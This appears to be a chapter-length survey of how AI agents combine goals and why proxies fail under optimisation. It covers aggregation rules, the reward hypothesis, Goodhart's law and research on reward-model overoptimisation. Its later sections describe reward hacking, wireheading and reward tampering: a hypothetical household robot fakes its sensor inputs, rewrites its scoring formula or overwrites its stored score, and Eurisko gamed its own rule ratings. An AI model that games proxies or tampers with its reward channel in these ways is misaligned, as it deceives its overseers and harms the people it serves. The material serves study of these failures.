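Designers who are willing to trade goals off against each other still have to choose an aggregation rule. Suppose plan A would leave the household robot's comfort, charge and learning at (0.9, 0.9, 0), and plan B would leave them at (0.55, 0.55, 0.55). The choice of plan depends on the rule:

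| Aggregation rule | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first, the others only to break ties | 0.90 | 0.55 | A |
| Original weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | A |
| Power average with p = 2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | A |
| Plain average (p = 1) | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
| Power average with p = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Lowest reading | 0 | 0.55 | B |
| Number of readings at 0.5 or above | 2 | 3 | B |

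Goertzel and colleagues suggested the power average as the formula for CogPrime's Pleasure. For positive p, plan A scores 0.9 × (2/3)^(1/p), while plan B scores 0.55 for any p. The two scores are equal when p is about 0.82. With a higher p, the robot prefers plan A, which gives it high comfort and charge but no learning, and with a lower p it prefers the balanced plan B. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power average approaches the lowest reading.

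Weighted sums have a limitation that no choice of weights can fix. Suppose the robot cares only about comfort and learning, and has three ways to spend the day. Pampering the resident gives (1, 0), exploring the house gives (0, 1), and a mixed day gives (0.45, 0.45). Let the weights be w for comfort and v for learning, both positive. The scores are:

- pampering: w
- exploring: v
- mixed day: 0.45 × (w + v)

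The larger of w and v is at least half their sum, so it is more than 0.45 times the sum. The mixed day therefore scores lower than pampering, exploring or both, whatever the weights. On a graph, the mixed day lies just below the straight line from pampering to exploring, and an agent that maximises a weighted sum never chooses a point below such a line. An agent that maximises its lowest reading does choose the mixed day, because the lowest reading is 0.45 on that day and 0 on each of the others.

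This is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which allows utility to be any function of the outcome, not just a weighted sum. A robot can use the lower of the two readings as its utility, choose the mixed day and satisfy all four axioms.

But the two goals amount to one only if the robot takes the minimum before it averages over possible outcomes. Suppose it could toss a coin between pampering and exploring. Whichever way the coin falls, one reading is 0, so the expected minimum is 0 and the robot prefers the mixed day. If it averages each reading first, comfort and learning both average 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. The robot then prefers the coin toss to the mixed day, to pampering and to exploring. An agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. A robot that takes the minimum of the averages therefore violates independence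 and has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

### The dispute over a single reward

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis makes a stronger claim than the theorem. A utility function can assign a single number to a whole day, but under the reward hypothesis that number must be the sum of rewards received during the day.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adds the hypothesis that intelligent abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising a reward in a rich enough environment. One of its examples is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. To maximise that reward, the robot would have to recognise dirty utensils, remember where it put them, and persuade young children to make less mess. Another example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and discovered new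 opening sequences. Sutton co-wrote the paper, but it treats the two hypotheses as separate. A single reward might be enough to produce intelligence without being able to express every goal.

Silver and colleagues wrote that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted combinations miss some of the best compromises, as in the case of the mixed day, and cannot give one objective strict priority over another. They proposed giving an agent a separate reward for each objective, which they consider more general because an agent that can handle any number of rewards can also handle one.

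They also argued that separate rewards make an agent easier to redirect. Suppose the resident's family decides that learning should count for half of the household robot's score instead of a fifth. If the robot has learned how each action affects comfort, charge and learning separately, it can recalculate at once. If it has only received the total, it has no record of which part came from learning. Separate rewards also help explain a bad decision, since the robot can report what it gave up and what it gained.

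Vamplew and colleagues draw some of their evidence from biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, rather than reproduction as their one goal. Even the need for salt involves several signals in the body. A region at the front of the brain may convert different rewards into something like a common currency, but the exchange rate depends on the animal's condition, so food is worth more to a hungry animal.

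A changing rate of exchange does not rule out a single utility function, because the function can include hunger as one of its inputs. The biological evidence is more useful for understanding how animals work internally. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop separate internal rewards, roughly as animals evolved separate drives, but they think it is more practical for designers to build in separate rewards.

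Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are already enough if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Each step's reward is then simply the increase in utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

To calculate this, an agent may have to remember its entire past. Bowling and colleagues asked when a reward can depend on the latest step alone, which researchers call a Markov reward. They proved that this requires a fifth axiom, which they named temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different futures. The step may shrink the difference in value between those futures by some factor γ, between 0 and 1, but it must not affect their comparison in any other way. If the five axioms hold, and only then, the utility of a history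 is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step. Suppose the robot has an equal chance of a concert or a quiet evening, and an hour's wait will come before one of them. When γ is 1, the axiom means that the robot should not care which one has the wait, since its chance of waiting is the same either way.

Some ordinary goals break this axiom. Suppose the resident wants to hear the newspaper in either the morning or the afternoon, and to play cards at the other time. In the afternoon, the robot does not remember what it did in the morning. Let x be the extra reward for reading rather than playing in the morning, and y the extra reward for reading in the afternoon. Reading only in the morning must earn more than reading twice, so x > x + y, which makes y negative. Reading only in the afternoon must earn more than playing cards twice, so y > 0. No pair of rewards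 satisfies both conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with rewards of this kind, and gave efficient methods for detecting them. Here the designers can solve the problem by giving the robot a record of the morning's activity and rewarding it for doing something different in the afternoon.

Goals with a minimum requirement can violate independence instead. Suppose the robot wants to learn as much as possible, provided that the resident's average comfort does not fall below an acceptable level. An ordinary day brings 1 unit of learning and leaves comfort exactly at that level. A day of experiments brings 3 units but leaves comfort 1 point short, so the robot prefers the ordinary day. Suppose each option then becomes a coin toss between that day and a day of rest, which brings no learning but leaves comfort 1 point above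 the level. The toss involving experiments brings an average of 1.5 units of learning and just meets the requirement, while the toss involving the ordinary day brings only 0.5. The robot now prefers the toss involving experiments, a reversal that independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals fall outside the reward hypothesis.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, showed more generally that when an agent has several rewards and a rule for combining their expected totals, a single Markov reward can rank all the agent's possible policies in the same way only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes rules that give one reward strict priority, maximise the lowest total, count the targets met or set a minimum requirement. If the rule is to maximise the lowest total, for instance,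 whether the robot should work on comfort or learning next may depend on how much of each it has already gained, which it is not possible to tell from the latest step.

According to these results, the reward hypothesis holds for only some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts it for every goal also accepts that any two goals can be compared. Abel and Ho list alternatives that can express goals a Markov reward cannot, including strict priority, minimum requirements and satisficing (accepting any result that is good enough).

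### A function that describes and a gauge that drives

The last step of the argument for a single goal needs care, even for an agent that satisfies every axiom. The theorem guarantees that a function describing the agent's choices exists, but not that the agent measures the function's value and tries to increase it.

Descriptions of this type are easy to produce. Skalse and Abate note that any fixed policy without random choices is the best policy for some reward. One such reward gives 1 for whatever the policy does in each situation and 0 for anything else. By this method, a self-closing door maximises a reward for closing. That reward was copied from the door's behaviour, so it adds nothing to what an observer already knew. Skalse and Abate mainly use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all possible policies correctly, because an agent in a complex environment often cannot find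 the best policy and the reward must also rank the imperfect ones it might find.

The original household robot chooses actions by predicting its satisfaction score, S. If a fault makes every predicted score equal to 1, the robot has no reason to prefer any action to another. A robot that attends to whichever reading is lowest has no such overall score. An engineer could write down a function that describes its choices, but the robot would not use that function, so an error in it would not affect the robot. A fault in the robot's comfort reading could still mislead it about comfort.

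Combining goals also does not change what they are about. If the robot's goals are that the resident should be comfortable and that she should see her friends, the combined function is about her comfort and her friends, not the robot's satisfaction. The theorem gives no reason to think that every coherent agent has the goal of maximising a self-measured satisfaction score. An agent can also calculate such a score without pursuing it, as CogPrime does with Pleasure.

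The form of a goal can matter even when the ranking of outcomes is the same. Abel and Ho give the example of somebody who wants to eat out less. Wanting to cook at home more is nearly the same goal, but it is easier to plan from, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, a designer needs to know what an artificial agent calculates, and from what inputs, to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that predicting an agent's behaviour from utility maximisation usually requires further assumptions about the agent.

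The argument for a single goal does establish that an agent satisfying the axioms has a definite rate of exchange between its goals in every situation, even if its designers never chose one. Suppose the household robot always works to raise its lowest reading, and its readings are 0.7 for the resident's comfort, 0.4 for charge and 0.2 for learning. Until learning reaches 0.4, the robot will not give up any learning for any improvement in the resident's comfort.

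## Why a measure fails when it is maximised

Goodhart's law applies to each of the household robot's readings, whether it adds them into one score or treats each as a separate goal. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, applies his remark to AI.

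The popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Her wording sounds as if it allows no exceptions, although Goodhart had described only a tendency. Neither version specifies how large the loss is or at what point it begins. Later mathematical work has partly answered these questions, and the answers depend on the kind of error in the measure.

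### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018. All four could affect the robot's comfort reading.

Regressional Goodhart can occur whenever the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. Suppose the robot tries fifty ways of spending an afternoon and repeats the one with the highest reading. That afternoon was probably better than most, but the wristband probably also overstated how good it was, so the repeat is likely to be worse than the reading suggested. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player.

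Extremal Goodhart occurs when an agent pushes a measure beyond the range in which it correlated with the goal. Between 17 and 22 degrees, a warmer room raises the resident's skin temperature and makes her more comfortable. At 32 degrees her skin temperature is even higher, but she is miserable. Designers find this harder to foresee than ordinary error because every test in the normal range supports the measure.

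In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. The resident smiles more and is more comfortable on days when her daughter visits. The robot can get more smiles by asking her to pose for photographs, but this does not make her more comfortable.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. If the robot rents films from a company and pays according to the comfort reading, the company could supply dull films that put the resident to sleep, since a sleeping person has a slow pulse and warm skin. The designers have the same problem with the robot if they use the reading to decide whether to replace it, and a capable robot could also tamper with the wristband.

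### Choosing by a noisy measure

Regressional Goodhart is the easiest mechanism to calculate. Let V be how good a plan really is for the resident and E the error in the robot's estimate, so that the robot sees

U = V + E

V and E are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since V and E vary equally, half of any high score is real on average:

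expected V, given U = U / 2

The robot now compares 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest U. The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen plan's U averages about √2 × 3.24 ≈ 4.58. Its expected V is only half that, about 2.29.

The robot's estimate is twice what the resident gets on average, but she is still much better off than with a plan picked at random, which has an expected V of 0. If the robot could see V directly, it would choose a plan with an expected V of 3.24. With a million plans instead of 1,000, the chosen plan's U rises to about 6.88 and its expected V to 3.44. Searching more plans therefore makes the estimate more misleading, but it also improves the plan the robot chooses.

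Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When V and E both average 0, it reduces to

expected V, given U = U × variance of V / (variance of V + variance of E)

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, V makes up only a tenth of a high score on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has a U of about 10.25 and an expected V of about 1.03. The formula is exact when V and E are both normal, and nearly exact when V is normal and E stays within a narrow range.

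An agent that knows these variances can correct its expectations. The correction does not change its choice if every plan has the same error variance, but it can change it when some estimates are noisier than others. If a familiar plan has a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25, and a new plan has a score of 4 and an error variance of 3, the corrected values are 3 × 1/1.25 = 2.4 and 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the agent should choose the familiar plan.

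In practice, a measure's errors are often systematic as well as random. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score that one language model gives another's answer as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The bias might favour long answers or flattery. A system in training can learn to exploit such a bias, for example by writing longer answers, but it cannot learn to turn random noise in its favour.

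### When extreme errors are common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. When a measure's errors are heavy-tailed, searching harder for a high score can lose everything that a moderate search gained.

Suppose the robot's estimates are exact except for one plan in a thousand, where a fault adds a large amount to the score. These amounts vary so widely that they alone determine how the faulty plans rank against each other, regardless of what the plans are worth. The robot picks the best plan unless at least one plan has a faulty score, in which case it picks a faulty plan with an expected V of 0.

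| Plans compared | Chance that none has a faulty score | Expected V of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | About 0 |

The resident does best when the robot compares between 100 and 200 plans. Beyond that, the growing risk of choosing a fault outweighs the benefit of comparing more plans.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the error has a heavy enough tail, the expected V of the options scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all options as the threshold rises without limit. In that case, a score of 1,000 could come from a very good plan or a very large error, but the error is so much more likely that the score is almost no evidence of how good the plan is.

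The proof assumes that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average, and that very high values of V are sufficiently rarer than very large errors. It also assumes that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it, which is a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, as with the bell curve, and V has no upper limit, expected V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

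Developers of language models often try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the new model gives every response the same probability as the old one. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty may not help if the scores are heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give a response that scores 10,000, which adds about 10 to its average score. By giving higher-scoring responses less often, a model can keep its average score high while the KL divergence approaches 0. If true value V is light-tailed, its average then stays close to where it started. This part of the argument does not assume that error and value are independent.

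In these cases, the gain disappears but the result is no worse than an arbitrary choice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the result as a move from the weak form to the strong one as the tail gets heavier.

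Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs that score a language model's responses. Both models' scores were close to a bell curve, one tested on 30,000 random strings of text and the other on 16,000 responses from a language model. They also searched for unusually high scores and found nothing extreme. These results suggest that both models' scores have light tails, although no search could cover all possible texts.

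Light-tailed errors can still make a measure fail if they depend on the true value, V. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, V is standard normal and the measure is exact for every option with a V below −1 or above 1. Options in between have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages 0 at every level of V, but nearly all of the very highest scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors. Even the strictest selection cannot raise expected V much above 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when the goal and the error both have light tails. This finding seems to conflict with the example, so it probably depends on further conditions.

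### Leaving out something people value

A measure can also be free of noise and still ignore part of what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources make it impossible to increase all the attributes forever, and a robot's objective includes only some of them.

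For a small example, let the resident value comfort and company equally, so that total value is comfort + company. The robot has limited time and energy, which means that

comfort² + company² ≤ 100

It starts with little comfort and a lot of company, and its instructions are to maximise comfort.

| Comfort | Company | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
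| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first, each extra point of comfort takes away much less than a point of company, so the resident gains. She stops gaining when comfort and company are equal, because one more point of comfort then takes away exactly one point of company. The robot has no reason to stop there, so it continues until she has no company at all and is worse off than at the start.

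Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this generally happens. If the robot settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its lowest possible level. Their main theorem is that maximising any objective that omits at least one attribute eventually pushes total value below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the table, company cannot fall below 0, so total value stops falling at 10.

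The theorem also assumes that any change, if it goes far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable, given the person's values and the available resources. The usual reason is diminishing returns, and without them the conclusion can fail. If each point of comfort were always worth two points of company to the resident and always required giving up exactly one, she would gain from every trade, and a robot that maximised comfort would serve her well.

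Designers can also avoid this conclusion in two ways. The first is to have the robot hold company fixed while it improves comfort, so that every gain in comfort is a real gain. However, they would have to protect many other attributes in the same way, and most of these are unknown. The second is to update the objective regularly, each time choosing the attributes that give the resident the most value for the resources used. In the example, they would ask for comfort until it reached 7.1 and then stop. Updating is sure to help only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and does not obstruct them. If the robot might destroy a lot of company for a tiny gain in comfort, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss. If the designers combine both methods and choose the objectives well, the robot eventually reaches the best possible state.

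An objective can do equal damage by including something extra, such as the battery charge in the household robot's score. Suppose an outing is worth 20 points but takes 100 hours to arrange, while the robot earns 1 point for every hour on its charger with a full battery. Arranging outings earns an average of 0.2 points an hour, so a robot that maximises its average hourly score stays on the charger. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a similar case, even a slight reward for a means to an end can lead to severe misalignment.

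### Proxies that no agent could game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which proxies for the true reward are safe however an agent optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if some change in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, and unhackable if no such change exists.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth twice as much. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot picks a definite set of rooms. It gives no points for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

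A small change in the true values can make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

Almost no proxy is safe when the robot can act at random. In the earlier case, each room is worth 1 point and the proxy ignores the kitchen. The robot could clean the kitchen every time and toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too. That policy is worth 1.5 points on average, but the proxy gives it only 0.5. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 point, and the proxy also gives it 1. The robot can therefore raise its proxy score by switching to a worse policy.

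Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, and the true reward distinguishes between at least some of them, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that come close to the highest proxy score, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

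This definition of safety is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A dishwashing score counts as hackable because it ranks a robot that washes the dishes above one that solves climate change and leaves them dirty. The score is still usable, since the robot will never come across a policy that solves climate change. The theorem shows that harmful changes exist for nearly every proxy, but not that an agent will find them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict the policies available to an agent, limit how far it optimises, or use methods that do not maximise a reward.

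### How the curve rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation continues. Developers of language models commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Because collecting enough human judgements to follow the whole process would have been expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They treated its score, called the gold score, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgements and used those as proxies.

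They optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The proxy score kept rising in both cases, but the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

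best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

The original model's average score is set at 0. The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. A higher α makes the early gains larger, and a higher β brings the decline sooner.

According to these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where e is about 2.72, and falls back to 0 when d is e times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. It would do worse than the original model only when choosing from more than about 200 billion answers.

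Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher peak gold scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

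Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because with such noise the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think that extremal Goodhart is mainly responsible. A proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length when the answers are already too long. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and similarly suspect that the errors depend on true value. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models. Their gold score is also a model's output, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that score and what people want.

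Later experiments found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from checking answers against a list of criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

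The true reward does not always rise at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes legal reasoning models trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under best-of-n and some similar methods, average true reward has at most one turning point as the proxy is optimised more strongly. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A decline is inevitable only for some relationships between proxy and true reward, although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

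The main revision to Gao and colleagues' account concerns data. They had varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy but found no clear formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true values of responses follow a bell curve. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

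√(the smaller of log M and K)

When K is smaller than log M, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. When log M is smaller, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores with noise-free comparisons, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, and log M fitted slightly better in the tests of the smallest proxy with noisy comparisons.

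### How far to optimise

One objection is that imperfect measures are useful. Nobody has a perfect measure of a good day or a good answer, and choosing by an imperfect one usually beats choosing at random. Most of the models and experiments support this, at least up to a point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that some errors do no harm at any level of optimisation. For example, a measure that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks them all correctly.

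*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that results depend on a proxy's accuracy among the best responses, rather than its accuracy overall. Khalaf and colleagues tested a proxy that was exact except for the top 5% of its scores, where it ranked responses in reverse. Once best-of-n was choosing from about 50 responses, a more cautious method achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n did.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a definition of reward hacking, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, that allows for moderate use of a proxy. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the agent's existing policy, and counts a proxy as hackable only if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. By this definition, the comfort-maximising robot has a hackable objective, because it reduced total value from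 12.4 to 10. A robot that stopped at 12.5 on the way down would have lost most of its gains, but the resident would be no worse off than at the start.

The practical difficulty is choosing how strongly to favour high scores. Khalaf and colleagues' cautious method picks a response at random from the candidates, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance, and a setting controls how much greater. When the best setting lies between the extremes, score and true value are uncorrelated among the responses picked at that setting. Favouring high scores more strongly than that lowers the average true value of the responses picked. Finding the best setting requires a sample of responses whose true value is known, perhaps from a slower and more expensive judge.

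Another approach is to stop optimising the proxy before the true reward can decline. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for this, given a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward. The rule prevented a decline in every test, but the average loss was between 10% and 44% of the available reward, depending on the environment.

Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that the limit on optimisation should depend on how much data the proxy has learned from. If a proxy has learned from 300,000 comparisons and one response in a hundred is relevant to a given question, their upper bound on the gain stops rising at a KL divergence of about 8.7. Best-of-n reaches that level at about 16,000 answers. Optimising further increases the risk of exploiting errors in the proxy without raising the bound.

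All these methods need information that the proxy score does not contain. The household robot's satisfaction score would keep rising after the turning point just as it did before, so a robot that uses only this score cannot detect when it has begun to make the resident's life worse.

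## Agents that raise the reading instead of improving the world

A robot that overheats the room to get a higher comfort reading still affects the resident. It could also raise the reading by tampering with its wristband, camera or memory, without affecting her at all. This is called wireheading, a term that goes back to 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into a reward area of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current with a lever. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy's survey of the same problem in machines, describes rats that pressed the lever without rest, crossed an electrified grid to reach it, lost interest in food and water, and died early.

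### Three routes to a higher score

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the problem by separating two rewards. The inner reward is the one the agent would see if it left its reward channel alone. The observed reward is the one it does see:

observed reward = d(inner reward)

The function d depends on what the agent has done to its surroundings. If the sensors work properly, d returns the inner reward unchanged. If the agent makes its sensor always report 1, d returns 1 for every inner reward.

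Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking and distinguish it from the others by whether an action is task-focused, meaning that it affects the reading only by changing the state of the world. If a robot reads the newspaper to the resident, the comfort score rises only because she is more comfortable. If it holds a photograph of her smiling face in front of the camera, the score rises however she feels, and this is wireheading. If it asks her to pose for photographs, she does smile, and the camera is right about her face. The fault is in treating smiles as comfort, so this is specification gaming but not wireheading.

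Tampering with inputs is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary action. A robot that turns its head, for example, changes what its camera sees without changing anything else. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore counts an action as tampering with the inputs only if it pushes the relationship between the world and the reading outside the range the designers intended.

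The household robot can raise its score in three ways. Its readings are again 0.7 for comfort, 0.4 for charge and 0.2 for learning. Its best plan that doesn't involve tampering with the readings is to read the newspaper, which has a predicted score of 0.66.

The agent can alter the inputs to its sensors by fastening the wristband to a warm, pulsing toy and hanging the photograph in front of the camera. Comfort then reads 1, and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72. The sensors and the formula work exactly as before, but the readings now come from a toy and a photograph.

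An agent can alter the code that computes its score, for example by replacing the formula with S = 1. The readings stay accurate but no longer affect the score.

The robot can write 1 into the place in memory that holds the score. The next time the formula runs, it will replace the 1 with 0.54, so the robot has to keep changing the score back to 1 or stop the formula from running.

Everitt and colleagues classify changes to the code that computes the reward, or to its output, as reward function tampering. They treat false inputs as a separate problem because the remedies differ.

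An early case was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s that could change its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to good results. One rule did nothing but look for highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Yampolskiy reports that Lenat dealt with such problems by separating the scoring code from the code Eurisko could modify.

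Africa and Ting prove that an agent that maximises its observed reward always prefers wireheading if rewards lie between 0 and 1, wireheading always brings 1, honest work brings less, and the agent can wirehead at any time. Suppose honest work brings 0.66 at each step, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step of delay. Wireheading from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One step of honest work followed by wireheading is worth 0.66 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.66. Delaying wireheading by one step loses 0.34 whatever the discount factor. The result no longer follows if tampering might lead somebody to disconnect the agent, because wireheading would then not be guaranteed to be available at every step.

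### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which goals would lead an agent to deceive itself. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and can change anything the agent is about to observe. At every step, the agent chooses an action and writes the program that the box runs. The box initially passes observations through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

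They compared four agents:

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward it observes | Shows itself a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
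| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be its estimate of the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1

The final 1 is a generous estimate of the reward from the agent's other actions if there is no box, since 1 is the highest possible reward. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. This threshold is about 75% if r is 0.66 and about 56% if r is 0.2.

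The goal-seeking agent needs less confidence to use the box because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. Suppose it could use the box to fake the right observations in two steps, or reach the goal honestly in five. If p is its confidence, using the box is worth at least p/4 and working honestly is worth at most 1/32, so the agent uses the box if p is above 1/8.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because it wrote the program that the box runs. It can learn from the output that a box exists, but not which of the many possible environments containing a box it is in. It has to observe the world to find that out. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect similar behaviour from an agent that is still learning this. They argue for most of their claims rather than proving them.

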